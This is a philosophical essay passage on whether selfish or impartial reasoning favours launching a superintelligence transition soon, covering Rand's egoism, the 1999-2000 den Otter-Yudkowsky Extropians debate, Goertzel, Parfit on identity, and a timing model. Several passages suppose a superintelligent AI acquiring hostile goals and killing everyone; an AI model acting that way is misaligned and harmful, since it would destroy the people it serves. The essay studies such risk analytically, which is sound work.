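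Rand distinguished the *standard* of value, which is human life in general, from each person's *purpose*, which is his own life. Ole Martin Moen builds on this in *Is Life the Ultimate Value*, arguing that life is the ultimate standard for practical reasoning while happiness is its ultimate purpose. He thinks Rand may have held the same view. Binswanger compared the standard to medical knowledge. Doctors use what they know about human bodies in general to judge what is healthy for one patient. Similarly, since nobody can foresee all the consequences of a choice, people have to use what they know about human life in general to judge what serves their own.

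Binswanger also objected to Nozick's reference to life and its "prolongation", saying that Rand nowhere spoke of prolonging life. If he is right, a cure for ageing would not serve the ultimate value merely by adding years. The years would have to be of the right sort, as they presumably would be for a healthy person who was enjoying life and had more to do.

### The prudent predator

Rand rejected the common assumption that egoists will sometimes have reason to harm others. She held that "the rational interests of men do not clash", provided that they do not want what they have not earned and that they deal with one another as traders, by voluntary exchange. People who live by force or fraud survive only because their victims produce things, and she thought they could succeed only briefly before destroying themselves along with their victims.

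The standard objection is the case of the prudent predator, a person who steals or kills only when the gain is large and the chance of being caught is tiny. Huemer compares him to a tribe that hunts buffalo. The tribe depends on the buffalo, but hunting them is not a bad strategy as long as they remain plentiful. Nozick imagined a parent who could implant a device in a child to make him follow moral principles except when breaking them would benefit him, for instance when he could gain a fortune by murdering someone. If morality is good only because it benefits the person who follows it, a loving parent should apparently want the device.

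Objectivists have answered in two ways. The practical answer is that crime benefits the criminal less than it seems to. In the Conjectures and Refutations discussion, Alan Forrester argued that a murderer would have to keep lying and guarding against discovery, and would lose the chance to cooperate with the people who had made the money. Much of this is true of ordinary criminals, but it may not hold for every possible crime, and Rand needed a claim about every case.

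Binswanger preferred to answer from principle. He argued that morality consists of fundamental policies that apply to all human beings, because they all have the same basic means of survival. Parasitism works only if most people are not parasites, so it cannot be such a policy. This argument might show that a predator could not recommend his way of life to everyone, but an egoist does not need to do that. He wants to know what will serve his own life, and he may have good evidence that other people will go on being honest.

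Rand could also say that a predator who lives comfortably to ninety is still not living as a rational being. Then no successful crime could count against her claim, and Huemer complains that "rational" and "man qua man" have become fudge words that she can stretch to exclude any counterexample. The flourishing reading fares better because it makes justice part of the good life. But it needs a separate argument that a just life is always better for the person who lives it, which is difficult to show without assuming that injustice is wrong.

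Choosing a date for a transition is an especially hard case for Rand's claim. The 70-year-old and the 20-year-old in the earlier table want different dates, though neither wants to steal anything or misjudges the odds. In a market, people who want different things can buy different things or decline to trade, but these two cannot have different dates for the same transition. A defender of Rand could say that the 70-year-old has no *rational* interest in a launch that endangers someone who has not agreed to it. This removes the conflict only by defining rational interests to exclude the ones that conflict.

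(The prisoner's dilemma raises a separate problem, in which each person does what is best for himself and everyone ends up worse off.)

### From the argument to a date

On the survival reading, ending ageing would be enormously valuable to the individual. Suppose a man has about 15 years to live if no transition ever comes, but could expect the 1,400 years that Bostrom estimates after a successful one. If he maximised his expected years of life, he should accept a launch even at a 98% risk of death, because 0.02 × 1,400 is 28 years, nearly twice what he has now. He would break even at a risk of almost 99%. Rand does not make this argument. It adds expected-value reasoning to the survival reading, and Binswanger's denial that she cared about prolonging life as such is a reason not to attribute it to her.

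Someone who aims to flourish would also value the cure, since she must be alive to flourish. But she might refuse a 98% risk to protect the good years she could already expect. Neither reading alone gives her a reason to hurry if she is young enough to wait for a safer launch.

Rand also held that every living human being is "an end in himself", that nobody should sacrifice others to himself or himself to others, and that nobody may start the use of physical force. *The Objectivist Ethics* does not say whether exposing people to a risk counts as force. There has to be a threshold, because counting every risk would forbid driving near pedestrians and counting none would allow a man to play Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger's head. A 20% launch risk is hard to place below that threshold, since it means an expected 1.6 billion deaths at the present world population.

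So the great value of my life to me does not by itself entitle me to impose such a risk on people who have not agreed to it. This is a fairly direct inference from Rand's rules. Rand also allowed governments to use force only against those who had started it, so an Objectivist could support a compulsory ban on launching if the launch itself amounted to force, but would otherwise have to oppose it. People who died of old age during a delay would have no complaint under these rules, because nobody would have attacked them. But a government that kept them from a treatment dangerous to nobody else would be violating their rights.

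It is less clear whether an egoist is entitled to these rules. Rand says each person is an end in himself, and Huemer asks for whom. If Smith's life is an end only for Smith, Rand has given Jones no reason not to sacrifice it. If it is an end for everybody, Jones has some reason to promote Smith's life for its own sake, and egoism is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about a man who spitefully steps on someone's gouty toes. An egoist has to say that this is wrong because spite is bad for the man himself. But the act counts as spite only because it hurts the other person, whom he ought to apologise to.

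The practical arguments against predation are also weakest here. They depend on the predator having to hide what he did and find people who will still trade with him. Somebody who launches a transition at a 20% risk will probably survive into a world without ageing, and the people he endangered may be grateful. If the launch goes wrong, nobody will be left to punish him. A survivalist who wants to condemn the launch therefore needs Rand's principle against using force, and has to support it with something besides its usefulness to the person who obeys it.

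### Strangers and people not yet born

In *The Ethics of Emergencies*, an essay in the same collection, Rand accepted that a person may have reason to help strangers in a disaster. She called such help an exception and an act of generosity, not a moral duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she approved of helping a stranger only when the risk to oneself was minimal. She still thought that a person who would do nothing to help the victim of a hit-and-run driver was a psychopath, and she based goodwill towards strangers on the fact that they too can value things.

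Rand described disasters as marginal and incidental to human life, but death from old age is neither. An Objectivist who applied her remarks to ageing would therefore have no duty to hurry the transition for the sake of the strangers who die each day. He might still want to hurry it, out of goodwill or because he saw a profit in it.

People not yet born get even less from the essay. They are not in an emergency, they have nothing to trade, and they cannot yet value anything. Rand's principle that every living human being is an end in himself does not, as worded, include them. They might still have a claim not to be harmed once they exist. A man who buries poison that kills a child born ten years later has surely used force against that child, and it would be odd for an Objectivist to excuse him because of the delay. But if a failed transition kills everyone, the people who would have been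 born later never exist, so they are not its victims, and the ban on force gives them no claim to come into existence.

An Objectivist can count the future among her own values. By "sacrifice" Rand meant giving up a greater value for a lesser one, so a woman who accepts a delay in the technology because her grandchildren's safety matters more to her than her own chance of benefiting sacrifices nothing. Rand would have asked whether that ranking was rational. In *Atlas Shrugged*, Galt promises to kill himself if his enemies torture the woman he loves, so Rand evidently thought a rational person could value someone enough to die for them. She seems less likely to have said the same about strangers in the year 3000.

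She was also suspicious of people who made a career of helping others. In a letter to the philosopher John Hospers, Rand (1961) called it morally evil to choose a full-time profession that consists of giving alms and is not supported by trade. This objection would not apply to safety researchers paid by people who want the results. She might have been less approving of someone who lived on donations and worked only for the benefit of unborn strangers, unless she regarded the donations as payment for his work.

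Charity raises a difficulty for Rand that resembles Butler's objection to psychological egoism, because a charitable person is moved by someone else's trouble. Her follower Nathaniel Branden tried to show that charity is egoistic by arguing that people who revere others as fellow human beings are revering their own lives. If this argument worked, it would presumably also apply to human beings a thousand years from now, giving an Objectivist more reason to care about them than *The Ethics of Emergencies* suggests.

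### Rand and the transhumanists

Few professional philosophers have taken Rand's work seriously, but her following has never depended on them. In Cato Unbound's *Why Ayn Rand?* (2010), Huemer rejected her egoism as a basis for defending liberty. He also remarked that hardly anyone but Objectivists found *The Objectivist Ethics* convincing. Neera Badhwar replied in Cato Unbound's *Omitting Practical Wisdom* (2010) that she could name many counterexamples.

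Some transhumanists have read Rand. In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Gennady Stolyarov responded to the worry that people who lived indefinitely would become like Rand's indestructible robot and lose their values. He quoted Galt's remark that achieving life "is not the equivalent of avoiding death" and argued that they would not. Rand's premises support him up to a point. A person who no longer aged could still die in an accident or be murdered, and would have to keep acting to stay alive, so they would still face the alternative of life or death.

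But Stolyarov also claimed, contrary to Rand, that an indestructible robot with human abilities would have values. He had good reason to disagree with her. If values depended on the possibility of death, each improvement in safety would bring people closer to a state where nothing mattered to them, and an Objectivist would have to hope that the technology never worked perfectly.

Stolyarov, a transhumanist, uses Rand's ideas in his essay but disagrees with her about a central premise. His essay is not evidence that the movement got its individualism from her. Yudkowsky's explanation, that this individualism was a reaction against communism, could also fit Rand, who grew up during the Russian Revolution and left the Soviet Union in the 1920s. But people can react against the same thing without following one another. Someone who wants the transition soon because he does not want to die need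 not accept any of the premises of *Atlas Shrugged*, or even have heard of it.

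## The dispute over personal survival among early Singularity advocates

In March 1999, Yudkowsky and a poster who signed himself den Otter argued on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, about whether a selfish person should want the Singularity soon. Den Otter said openly that his own survival came first. Yudkowsky reopened the argument a year later with a message called *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000). Den Otter wanted to delay the transition and Yudkowsky wanted it as fast as possible, the reverse of what one might expect from an egoist and an altruist.

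Both men thought people would eventually be able to upload their minds to computers, and that an uploaded mind could then make itself superintelligent. They disagreed about whether the first superintelligence should be an AI or an uploaded human.

### An egoist's reasons to wait

Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, replied to a message in which Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. Yudkowsky expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He thought the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to become superintelligent was 2020, and for a human being, 2040. By these estimates, even the AI would probably come too late unless people hurried, and he did not think they could be choosy about what kind of Singularity they got.

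Den Otter argued that no human could predict what a superintelligence would do, whether it had started as a machine or as a person, and that everyone else would be completely at its mercy. He would accept a Singularity only if he became superintelligent himself. A rational person, he wrote, would delay it "at (almost?) any cost" until that was possible.

Den Otter defended putting survival first by arguing that staying alive is always a good decision, if only because it buys time to think about questions such as whether morality is objective. If an objective morality told him to die, he would ignore it. But if survival matters because it buys time, it is a means to other ends, and the argument fails when someone can serve those ends better by dying, as a soldier who throws himself on a grenade does. In the later thread, he conceded that survival for its own sake is "rather pointless" and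 that ultimate ends are arbitrary (den Otter, 2000). He wanted to live and saw no reason to give that up, so he was claiming much less than Rand, who tried to derive all values from the need to live.

Den Otter proposed escaping any coming nanotechnological war in a space vehicle that could keep its passengers alive for at least ten years, or in a basic colony on Mars, where research on uploading would continue. Yudkowsky (1999) replied the same day that this plan had effectively no chance of working. He also asked why he should help build a colony if only den Otter would benefit.

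In a message to another member, Michael Lorrey, den Otter (1999) proposed that a small group pool its money and skills under a contract and upload simultaneously, so that no one would need to trust the others. Lorrey wanted to screen candidates for integrity. Den Otter answered that he trusted no one, that clever liars would pass any test, and that even a kind person's ethics might change beyond recognition after uploading.

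### One fate for everyone

Yudkowsky mainly replied that den Otter could not arrange a better fate for himself than for other people. "We're all in this together," he wrote. "There are no differential choices between humans." He saw effectively no chance that some people would become superintelligent and remain themselves while the rest died.

One of his reasons was that anyone whose self survived the change would not kill their fellow humans. That may be true of most people, but it was doubtful in the case of den Otter, who in a later message called erasing the rest of humanity "optional" and thought that all newly superintelligent minds would do it if it were the most logical course.

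Yudkowsky's other reason, which did not depend on kindness, was that if superintelligent AIs turned out to be hostile, superintelligent humans almost certainly would be too, and that the first to become superintelligent would not allow a second. He put den Otter's chance of being first at no more than one in a hundred, and said that everybody who shared den Otter's ambition would be trying to sabotage him.

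This argument covers the transition itself but not the wait beforehand. An AI that spares everyone can spare only the people who are still alive, so a delay affects a 70-year-old and a 20-year-old very differently even if the transition affects them alike. The choice of date therefore favors some people over others, though perhaps no choice about the kind of transition does.

### Thirty per cent against a tenth of one per cent

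By 2000 Yudkowsky had proposed building a specific alternative, a "Sysop" (short for system operator). This superintelligent AI would let people upload and do as they liked but would stop them from harming one another. Yudkowsky (2000) asked whether this or private uploading was the better choice "from a strictly selfish perspective". He pointed out that delay was dangerous for den Otter too, because even someone indifferent to other people's deaths could be hit by a truck.

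The next day Yudkowsky reduced the choice to two options. The Sysop offered at least a 30% chance of survival, while uploading without a Sysop offered at most 0.1%, because only one member of a group of a thousand could win. When den Otter asked where the numbers came from, Yudkowsky admitted that he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air", though the 0.1% followed from symmetry. He later defended a range of 10% to 70% instead. He argued that going below 10% would require knowing that AIs could not be given stable goals, or that they would discover hostile goals of their own, and that nobody knew enough to go below 10% or above 70%.

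Den Otter accepted the range as "reasonable enough", but not the 0.1%. He expected the group to be much smaller than a thousand. He also thought that uploaded people of roughly equal power would deter one another, as nuclear states do, and that only if deterrence failed would they fight until one was left. If q is the probability that they keep the peace, then even in a group of a thousand each member survives with probability

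q + (1 − q) / 1,000

which reaches 30% when q is also about 30%. That assumes uploading works and arrives in time. If there is only an even chance of this, q has to be about 60%.

Yudkowsky expected deterrence to fail because a first strike could succeed. He also argued that self-improvement is a runaway process, so the members of the group would not stay level for long, and whoever pulled ahead would build a Sysop before anyone else could. Neither he nor den Otter had evidence about how such minds behave. But den Otter's plan required the members of even a small group to stay roughly equal while rewriting themselves, which seems hard to achieve.

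Yudkowsky also tried to show that a selfish person should settle for a share. He asked whether den Otter would prefer one six-billionth of the solar system's mass for certain or a one-in-six-billion chance of all of it. Den Otter chose the certain share but called the odds unrealistic. Yudkowsky then compared a 10% to 70% chance of 10⁴⁷ particles under the Sysop with a chance of between one in a billion and one in a thousand of 10⁵⁶ particles through uploading. Uploading gives more particles on average, even at one-in-a-billion odds. The comparison favours the Sysop only because, as Yudkowsky said, a thousand times as much mass is not a thousand times as much fun.

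Den Otter replied that he cared about threats to his survival, not particles, and that he also cared about being free. Yudkowsky thought this was confused, because control was only a means to survival and den Otter was holding on to it even where it lowered his chances. This is a good criticism of someone who wants only to survive, but someone who values independence for its own sake can answer that life under a Sysop would be worth less to him. If the Sysop had a 30% chance of success and uploading had 0.1%, he should choose uploading only if life under a Sysop were worth less than a three-hundredth of an independent life. If uploading had a 10% chance, which den Otter thought more realistic, the threshold would be a third.

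Den Otter and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what would count as surviving. Den Otter wanted a continuous path from his present self to whatever he became. Yudkowsky thought rapid self-improvement might well destroy a personality, and that if den Otter became a superintelligence with none of his original thoughts, emotions or motives, he would be dead. He suggested it might be safer to let a Sysop do the upgrading. Both worried about the last condition of taking part, which was remaining oneself afterwards, and neither could show that his route would meet it.

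Yudkowsky claimed that the correct action was the same for an egoist, an altruist and someone who wanted to serve whatever objective purpose the universe might have. Den Otter said Yudkowsky's approach made sense as "a last desperate effort of a dying race" if nanotechnology would soon become uncontrollable and AI was much easier to create than enhanced humans. If there was more time, he thought a selfish person should work on uploading. Yudkowsky replied that they were in the first situation.

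The dispute depended less on egoism than on two factual questions. Yudkowsky's position held only if nobody could improve their own odds much by acting separately and if waiting was more dangerous than starting. Den Otter's required enough time for uploading, and enough stability among uploaded people for his efforts to succeed. Another list member, Xiaoguang Li, whom den Otter quoted, found both men's logic nearly flawless and attributed the disagreement to premises that each considered self-evident.

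### Globalism

*The Singularitarian Principles* included a rule, which Yudkowsky called Globalism, for people with selfish motives. It required anyone who worked for the Singularity to be willing to share whatever fate they expected for the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky did not demand altruism, so a person could be in it "for the godhood" if she believed that everyone else could have godhood too. She could also believe that the first group to build an AI would control the universe, as long as she was willing to let another Singularitarian build it.

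Yudkowsky compared being a Singularitarian to being a libertarian. Someone who supports liberty for everyone because it makes his own safer is still a libertarian, but someone who wants liberty only for himself is not. Similarly, he said that a woman who hoped to be the first upload and leave everyone else "out in the cold" was a posthumanist, not a Singularitarian. He did not name den Otter, but the description nearly fits him.

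Defining a movement by Globalism can exclude den Otter from it but gives him no reason to change his mind. Globalism also requires very little of anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the facts. He thought the forces involved would sweep over human differences like a tidal wave across a pond. If he was right, people who agree to share humanity's fate are agreeing to something they could not have avoided.

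The rule also doesn't prevent a selfish person from hurrying. A 90-year-old who launches a transition with a 20% risk of killing everyone faces the same risk as every infant on Earth, but he may be risking only three or four years of life, while each infant is risking eighty. Globalism, as Yudkowsky stated it, doesn't account for this difference.

### Solidarity and the case for speed

Yudkowsky's reasons for speed, the danger of nanotechnological war and the deaths from old age, belong to a second principle, Solidarity. He wanted a superintelligence to come before a superweapon because it could at least have a conscience. (A further principle, Nonsuppression, ruled out trying to stop the weapons by suppressing nanotechnology.)

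The danger of war gave almost everyone a reason to hurry, whatever their ethics. An egoist would fear dying in a war, a parent would fear for her children, and an impartial person would count all the victims and perhaps the generations who would never be born. One can therefore infer little from this danger about whose interests Yudkowsky was counting.

His wish to keep his four grandparents alive was partial, because he cared about them as his own grandparents, and it resembles what Broad called self-referential altruism. It was not selfish, since he was about twenty and could expect to outlive a long delay. His concern for the many other people who would die because of a delay was impartial, at least among those already living. The plainly selfish reasons, such as the truck, appear mainly in his messages to den Otter, where he was trying to persuade an egoist.

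One of his reasons did not depend on the interests of anyone alive. He thought that creating a superintelligence might still be a goal all of humanity could share even if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, himself included. Dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. No selfish or partial reason could support this view, and many impartial people would also reject it.

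Apart from the threat of war, Yudkowsky's case for speed relied on his claim that delay would not improve humanity's options. In an earlier exchange with den Otter, Yudkowsky (1998) had asked, "Why push it off, even if we could?" If a ten-year delay leaves the launch risk at 20%, people not yet born have an 80% chance either way, so saving even one grandparent is reason enough not to wait. If the delay cuts the risk to 15%, the grandparents' lives have to be weighed against a five-percentage-point better chance for everybody who comes later. Yudkowsky could cite his grandparents without asking how much their lives should count because he had assumed that delay would bring almost no benefit.

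### What would count as failure

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a proposal for building a self-improving AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005, gives a different ranking. It defines failure as any event that destroys all intelligent life in the solar system and so makes the Singularity permanently impossible. A war that killed billions would "probably count as at least a partial failure". Yudkowsky used similar terms on the mailing list, where another member, Technotranscendence (2000), quotes him calling the death of most of Earth's population a partial loss and the death of everything in the solar system a total one.

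By this standard, the plan could succeed even if Yudkowsky, his grandparents and most other people died, as long as the survivors created a superintelligence. He hoped to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible. But when he set the goal, he put the survival of intelligent life above that of any individual, including the people doing the work.

Den Otter regarded his own death as a total loss, while Yudkowsky's goal was the survival of intelligent life. These priorities could still lead them to favor the same plan. A self-sufficient colony on Mars, which den Otter wanted, would have served Yudkowsky's goal too, because intelligent life could then survive a war on Earth. Yudkowsky rejected the colony because he thought it could not be built in time, not because it conflicted with his goal.

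### Goertzel's alternative

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave no special priority to his own survival or anyone else's. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), he asked what values should guide the universe after a transition and proposed "Voluntary Joyous Growth", the principle of maximising happiness, growth and choice. By growth he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe.

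Goertzel included choice partly because he thought humanity would probably not survive under a rule that valued only happiness and growth, which might favour replacing human beings with something happier and more productive. Adding choice gives some weight to people's wish to go on living, but does not guarantee that it will prevail. When two beings want incompatible things, Goertzel would favour the choice that leads to more happiness and growth overall.

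These are agent-neutral standards. If a 70-year-old wants to launch now and a 20-year-old wants to wait, both preferences count, but neither gets extra weight from the person holding it because the life at stake is their own. Goertzel was fond of his family, his pets and his Jimi Hendrix CDs, but he did not treat attachment to existing things as a primary value. Yudkowsky's grandparents would matter under his principle because they were conscious beings who wanted to live, and everyone else's grandparents would matter for the same reason.

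The principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth does not by itself determine when the transition should happen, because an early transition might bring more joy and growth or might end both. Goertzel wanted research on fairly primitive AIs before anyone decided whether to proceed. He also described a more conservative position, "Cautious Developmentalism", which would keep human life largely as it is and allow only slow, careful research. In its most extreme form, the present generation would leave the decision to later ones and concentrate on ensuring that they could make it. Goertzel tentatively preferred to build an AI guided by Voluntary Joyous Growth.

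Den Otter also wanted delay, but only until he could upload. Someone who leaves the decision to later generations accepts that she will probably die first, along with everyone she knows. That choice could be reasonable if later generations will be much better at making the transition safe, but it also assumes that things are "basically good" now. Den Otter, who called ageing "nature's default death sentence", would hardly have agreed.

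### Yudkowsky's reversal

Den Otter (2000) wanted to restrain AI research but did not expect a legal ban to work. Den Otter suggested instead that concerned people approach the leading scientists and their funders and explain that the research might wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky worried that any delay in AI research would last until nanotechnology caused a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky later came to see progress in AI as the danger. In Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he imagined researchers working together on an island, so that publishing their results would not bring the end of the world closer. But he still doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for long on a planet full of computers. In their 2025 book, he and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would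 kill everyone, and they propose a ban that he had once thought harmful and futile.

By then he had given up several of his old premises. The year 2015 had passed without a nanotechnological war, so waiting no longer looked like the greater danger. He had also abandoned the probability range he defended to den Otter, when he argued that putting the chance of success below 10% meant claiming knowledge nobody had. He now has to claim some of that knowledge, at least about AIs built by present methods.

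He kept the premise that everyone shares one fate, but with the new odds, even a selfish old person has a reason to wait. The 70-year-old should refuse a ten-year delay if the launch risk is 20%. If the risk is 99%, however, launching today gives him only a 1% chance of living to see a successful launch. If ten years of work lowered the risk only to 98%, his chance would rise to 1.4% (0.7 × 2%), even after allowing for the 30% risk of dying first, so he should accept the delay.

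## How a person's odds of taking part change the preferred date

The examples so far have compared two dates at a time, such as today and ten years from now. To find the best of all possible dates, one has to know how a person's chance of taking part changes as the wait gets longer. That chance is a product of four others:

chance of taking part = chance of being alive at the date × chance of surviving the launch × chance of having access to the benefits × chance of remaining oneself

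Each is the chance of meeting one condition, given that the person has met the ones before it.

Waiting lowers the first chance, because people die in the meantime, and may raise the second, because safety work may reduce the launch risk. If the other two chances are the same on every date, they don't affect which date is best. For example, if a woman thinks she has a one in ten chance of ever being able to afford the new treatments, her chance of taking part is a tenth of what it would otherwise be on every date, so her best date doesn't change.

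A person's chance of access could also change over time. Bostrom says that citizens of the country leading the development might benefit more than others. Someone in a country that is catching up would then have a reason to wait, while someone in one that is falling behind would have a reason to hurry. Each year that a person's chance of access grows by 1% of its current value, the growth cancels one percentage point of personal hazard.

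### Remaining oneself

Den Otter and Yudkowsky both worried that rapid self-improvement might destroy the person who went through it. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this kind of worry puts too much weight on identity. Gustafsson (2017) defines what matters in survival as the relation that gives people prudential reasons to care whether their survival will be good or bad. Most people assume this relation is identity, and Parfit challenged that assumption. If they are right, I have a selfish reason to care about a woman living in 2500 only if she will be me.

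Parfit's argument uses an imaginary operation. Surgeons move half of his brain into an empty skull and destroy the other half. If the operation works, the person who wakes up is Parfit on any plausible view. Now suppose that the surgeons save both halves and put each in a different body. (In the version given in *Personal Identity and What Matters*, the patient is one of identical triplets, the two halves of his brain are equally capable, and his brothers provide the bodies.) Each of the two people who wake up is related to Parfit just as the single survivor was. But they are two people, and he cannot be identical to both. Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, set out the argument in three steps:

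1. When both halves survive, the patient is related to each of the two people in a way that includes everything worth caring about in survival.
2. Nobody can truly say that the patient is identical to either of them.
3. So what matters in survival must be something other than identity.

The first premise is plausible because the relation contained everything that mattered when only one half survived, and it is hard to see how the other half's survival could make the operation as bad as death.

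As Parfit describes it, David Lewis kept identity by holding that the case involves two people all along, who share a body and a mind until the operation and then separate. Mark Johnston accepted the first premise but noted that Parfit considered it indeterminate whether the patient is either of the resulting people. Johnston argued that nobody can conclude that identity doesn't matter unless the relation is definitely not identity. Parfit found it implausible that it should matter greatly whether a future person is definitely not me, but not matter at all whether he definitely is me.

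The argument is still controversial. Gustafsson thinks that it fails against the common belief as Parfit meant it, but that a modified version succeeds. Olson objects in *Parfit's Metaphysics and What Matters in Survival* that Parfit's conclusions depend on an unstated and contentious assumption about which material objects exist, and that this weakens his claim that identity is unimportant.

Even if the argument works, it does not show what matters instead of identity. Parfit's answer was psychological connectedness (direct links such as memories and intentions) and continuity (overlapping chains of such links), produced by any cause. He admitted that the operation does not support "any cause", since each of the resulting people has part of his original brain. So a person could accept his conclusion about identity and still refuse to upload her mind to a computer.

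Parfit also discussed a machine that destroys a person's brain and body and builds an exact replica. He thought "Will the replica be me?" is an empty question, because one could know everything that would happen without answering it. But he conceded that he might find it hard to believe the question was empty if he were inside the machine, asking whether he was about to die.

Parfit's view makes the fourth condition easier to meet in one way and harder in another. An uploaded copy might preserve what matters even if nobody can say whether it is the same person. But connectedness comes in degrees. A woman who survives a successful transition by a thousand years may keep few of her present memories or aims, so she might have less reason today to care about her life in the thirtieth century than about next year.

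### The worth of a very long life

The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that an endless life could be worth having. His example came from a Karel Čapek play in which Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir that stops her from ageing. At 342 she is bored, indifferent and cold, and she refuses to take any more and dies. According to John Martin Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin, Williams thought that immortality would *necessarily* be unappealing for creatures like us.

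Williams used the term "categorical desires" for desires that give a person a reason to stay alive, such as the desire to finish a book or see her children grow up. Other desires, such as the desire for lunch, matter to her only if she will be alive anyway. He argued that someone whose character stays the same will eventually do everything her categorical desires could lead her to do, and will then be bored. If her character changes enough to give her new desires, it is unclear why her present self should look forward to satisfying them.

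Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures are repeatable. According to the philosophy blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020), he argued that these pleasures go stale if repeated mechanically, but need not if suitably spaced. A woman who would be sick of her favourite symphony after hearing it every day for a month may enjoy it once a year for centuries. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) adds that some categorical desires, such as a scientist's desire to understand the universe, may be inexhaustible. It also reports the suggestion that people could recover old desires by forgetting that they had satisfied them. Forgetting would cure boredom but weaken the connections that Parfit thought mattered.

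Fischer's reply seems right about many people, though perhaps not everyone. Boredom is also a smaller problem after a transition than in Williams's argument, because ending ageing does not force anyone to live forever. Elina Makropulos could stop taking the elixir. If a person can do the same, boredom limits how many added years are worth having but does not make the first few centuries any worse.

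Some people would set the limit much lower. Bostrom discusses a "full cup" view, on which living much beyond 70 makes a person little better off. He thinks this view appeals to people because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which a successful transition might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

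### Deriving the date

Suppose for now that life after the transition is worth so much more than the years before it that only the chance of taking part counts. Suppose also that the chances of access and of remaining oneself do not change with time. A person with a constant personal hazard h has a chance of e^(−ht) of being alive after t years, where e is about 2.718. Let the launch risk start at r0 and fall exponentially:

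r = r0·e^(−kt)

The number k measures how quickly safety improves. If k is 0.1 a year, the risk halves about every seven years. The best date is the one that maximises

e^(−ht)(1 − r)

During a short further delay, a person loses a fraction of her chance at the yearly rate h, because she may die. She also gains, because the launch risk falls at the rate kr, which is kr / (1 − r) as a fraction of her chance of surviving the launch. She should keep waiting as long as the gain is greater than the loss. At the best date they are equal:

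kr / (1 − r) = h

Solving for r gives a rule: launch when

r = h / (h + k)

The wait until then is

t = (1/k) × ln(r0(h + k) / h)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the formula gives a negative number, the launch risk is already below the level she should accept, and she should launch at once.

The table applies the rule to three people and to a fourth who counts only humanity's long future. For the fourth, h is the yearly chance of losing that future in some other way, such as a war or a pandemic that kills everyone. All the inputs are invented. The launch risk starts at 20%, and k is 0.1 a year.

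| What counts | Yearly hazard | Launch when the risk is | Wait | Chance if launched now | Chance at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person at low risk | 0.2% | 2.0% | 23 years | 80% | 93.6% |
| A person at moderate risk | 2% | 16.7% | 1.8 years | 80% | 80.3% |
| A person at high risk | 10% | already low enough | none | 80% | 80% |
| Humanity's long future | 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years | 80% | 99.4% |

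With these inputs, anyone whose hazard is above 2.5% a year should want to launch at once.

The person at moderate risk has little reason to insist on her best date. It improves her chance by only a third of a percentage point over launching now, and waiting five years would leave her with 79.5%. The others have more to lose from a bad date. If the person at high risk had to wait 23 years for the low-risk person's best date, his chance would fall from 80% to about 10%.

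The best wait for the long future rises slowly as the hazard falls. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses an estimate that natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe each century. That is one in a million per year, a hundredth of the hazard in the table. If these were the only threats to humanity, the best wait would rise from 53 years to about 99. At such low hazards, each tenfold reduction adds only 23 years.

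A person's estimate of today's launch risk can matter more than her age. If that risk starts at 80% instead of 20%, the person at moderate risk should wait nearly 16 years, and even the person at high risk should wait almost five. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65. He finds arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, and someone with his expectations can oppose haste for selfish reasons.

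The effect reverses if a failed launch would kill only half of humanity. If nobody can predict who would die, each person's risk from a launch today is 10%, and the person at moderate risk should launch at once.

### Counting oneself and the future

Suppose the person at moderate risk gives equal weight to her own chance of taking part and to humanity's chance of a long future, and counts each stake as one unit. She should then choose the date that maximises the average of the two chances. That date has no neat formula, but a numerical search gives a wait of about eight years and eight months, with a launch risk of 8.4%. Compared with the date that is best for her alone, her chance would be about three percentage points lower, at 77%, and humanity's would be about eight points higher, at 91.5%.

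This compromise is much closer to her selfish date of 1.8 years than to the 53 years that would be best for the future. The launch risk falls by less each year, so most of the benefit of safety work comes early, while her chance of dying keeps accumulating.

The best wait also depends on the units, as it did for the weight w. If she keeps equal weights but counts the future's stake as ten units, the best wait is about 28.5 years, and her own chance falls to 56%.

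### When the launch risk does not fall so neatly

If safety does not improve, k is zero and waiting has no benefit. The person at high risk and the guardian of humanity's future should then both launch at once, whether the launch risk is 20% or 90%, since delay only adds a chance of dying from something else. This was roughly Yudkowsky's position in 2000. McAleese suggests that the danger might even increase with delay, because a war could make AI more dangerous, as could a hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up during a pause and allows AI to advance abruptly when work resumes.

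Safety work might also remove only part of the risk. Suppose half of the original 20% is permanent and the other half falls as before. The low-risk person's wait drops from 23 years to about 17, and the moderate-risk person should no longer wait. The best wait for the long future falls from 53 years to 47.

McAleese guessed that an AI launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that research might reduce this by about one percentage point a year. He expected the risk to fall at a roughly constant rate because he thought that the growing number of researchers and the increasing relevance of their work might offset the easy problems running out. He called both estimates very uncertain.

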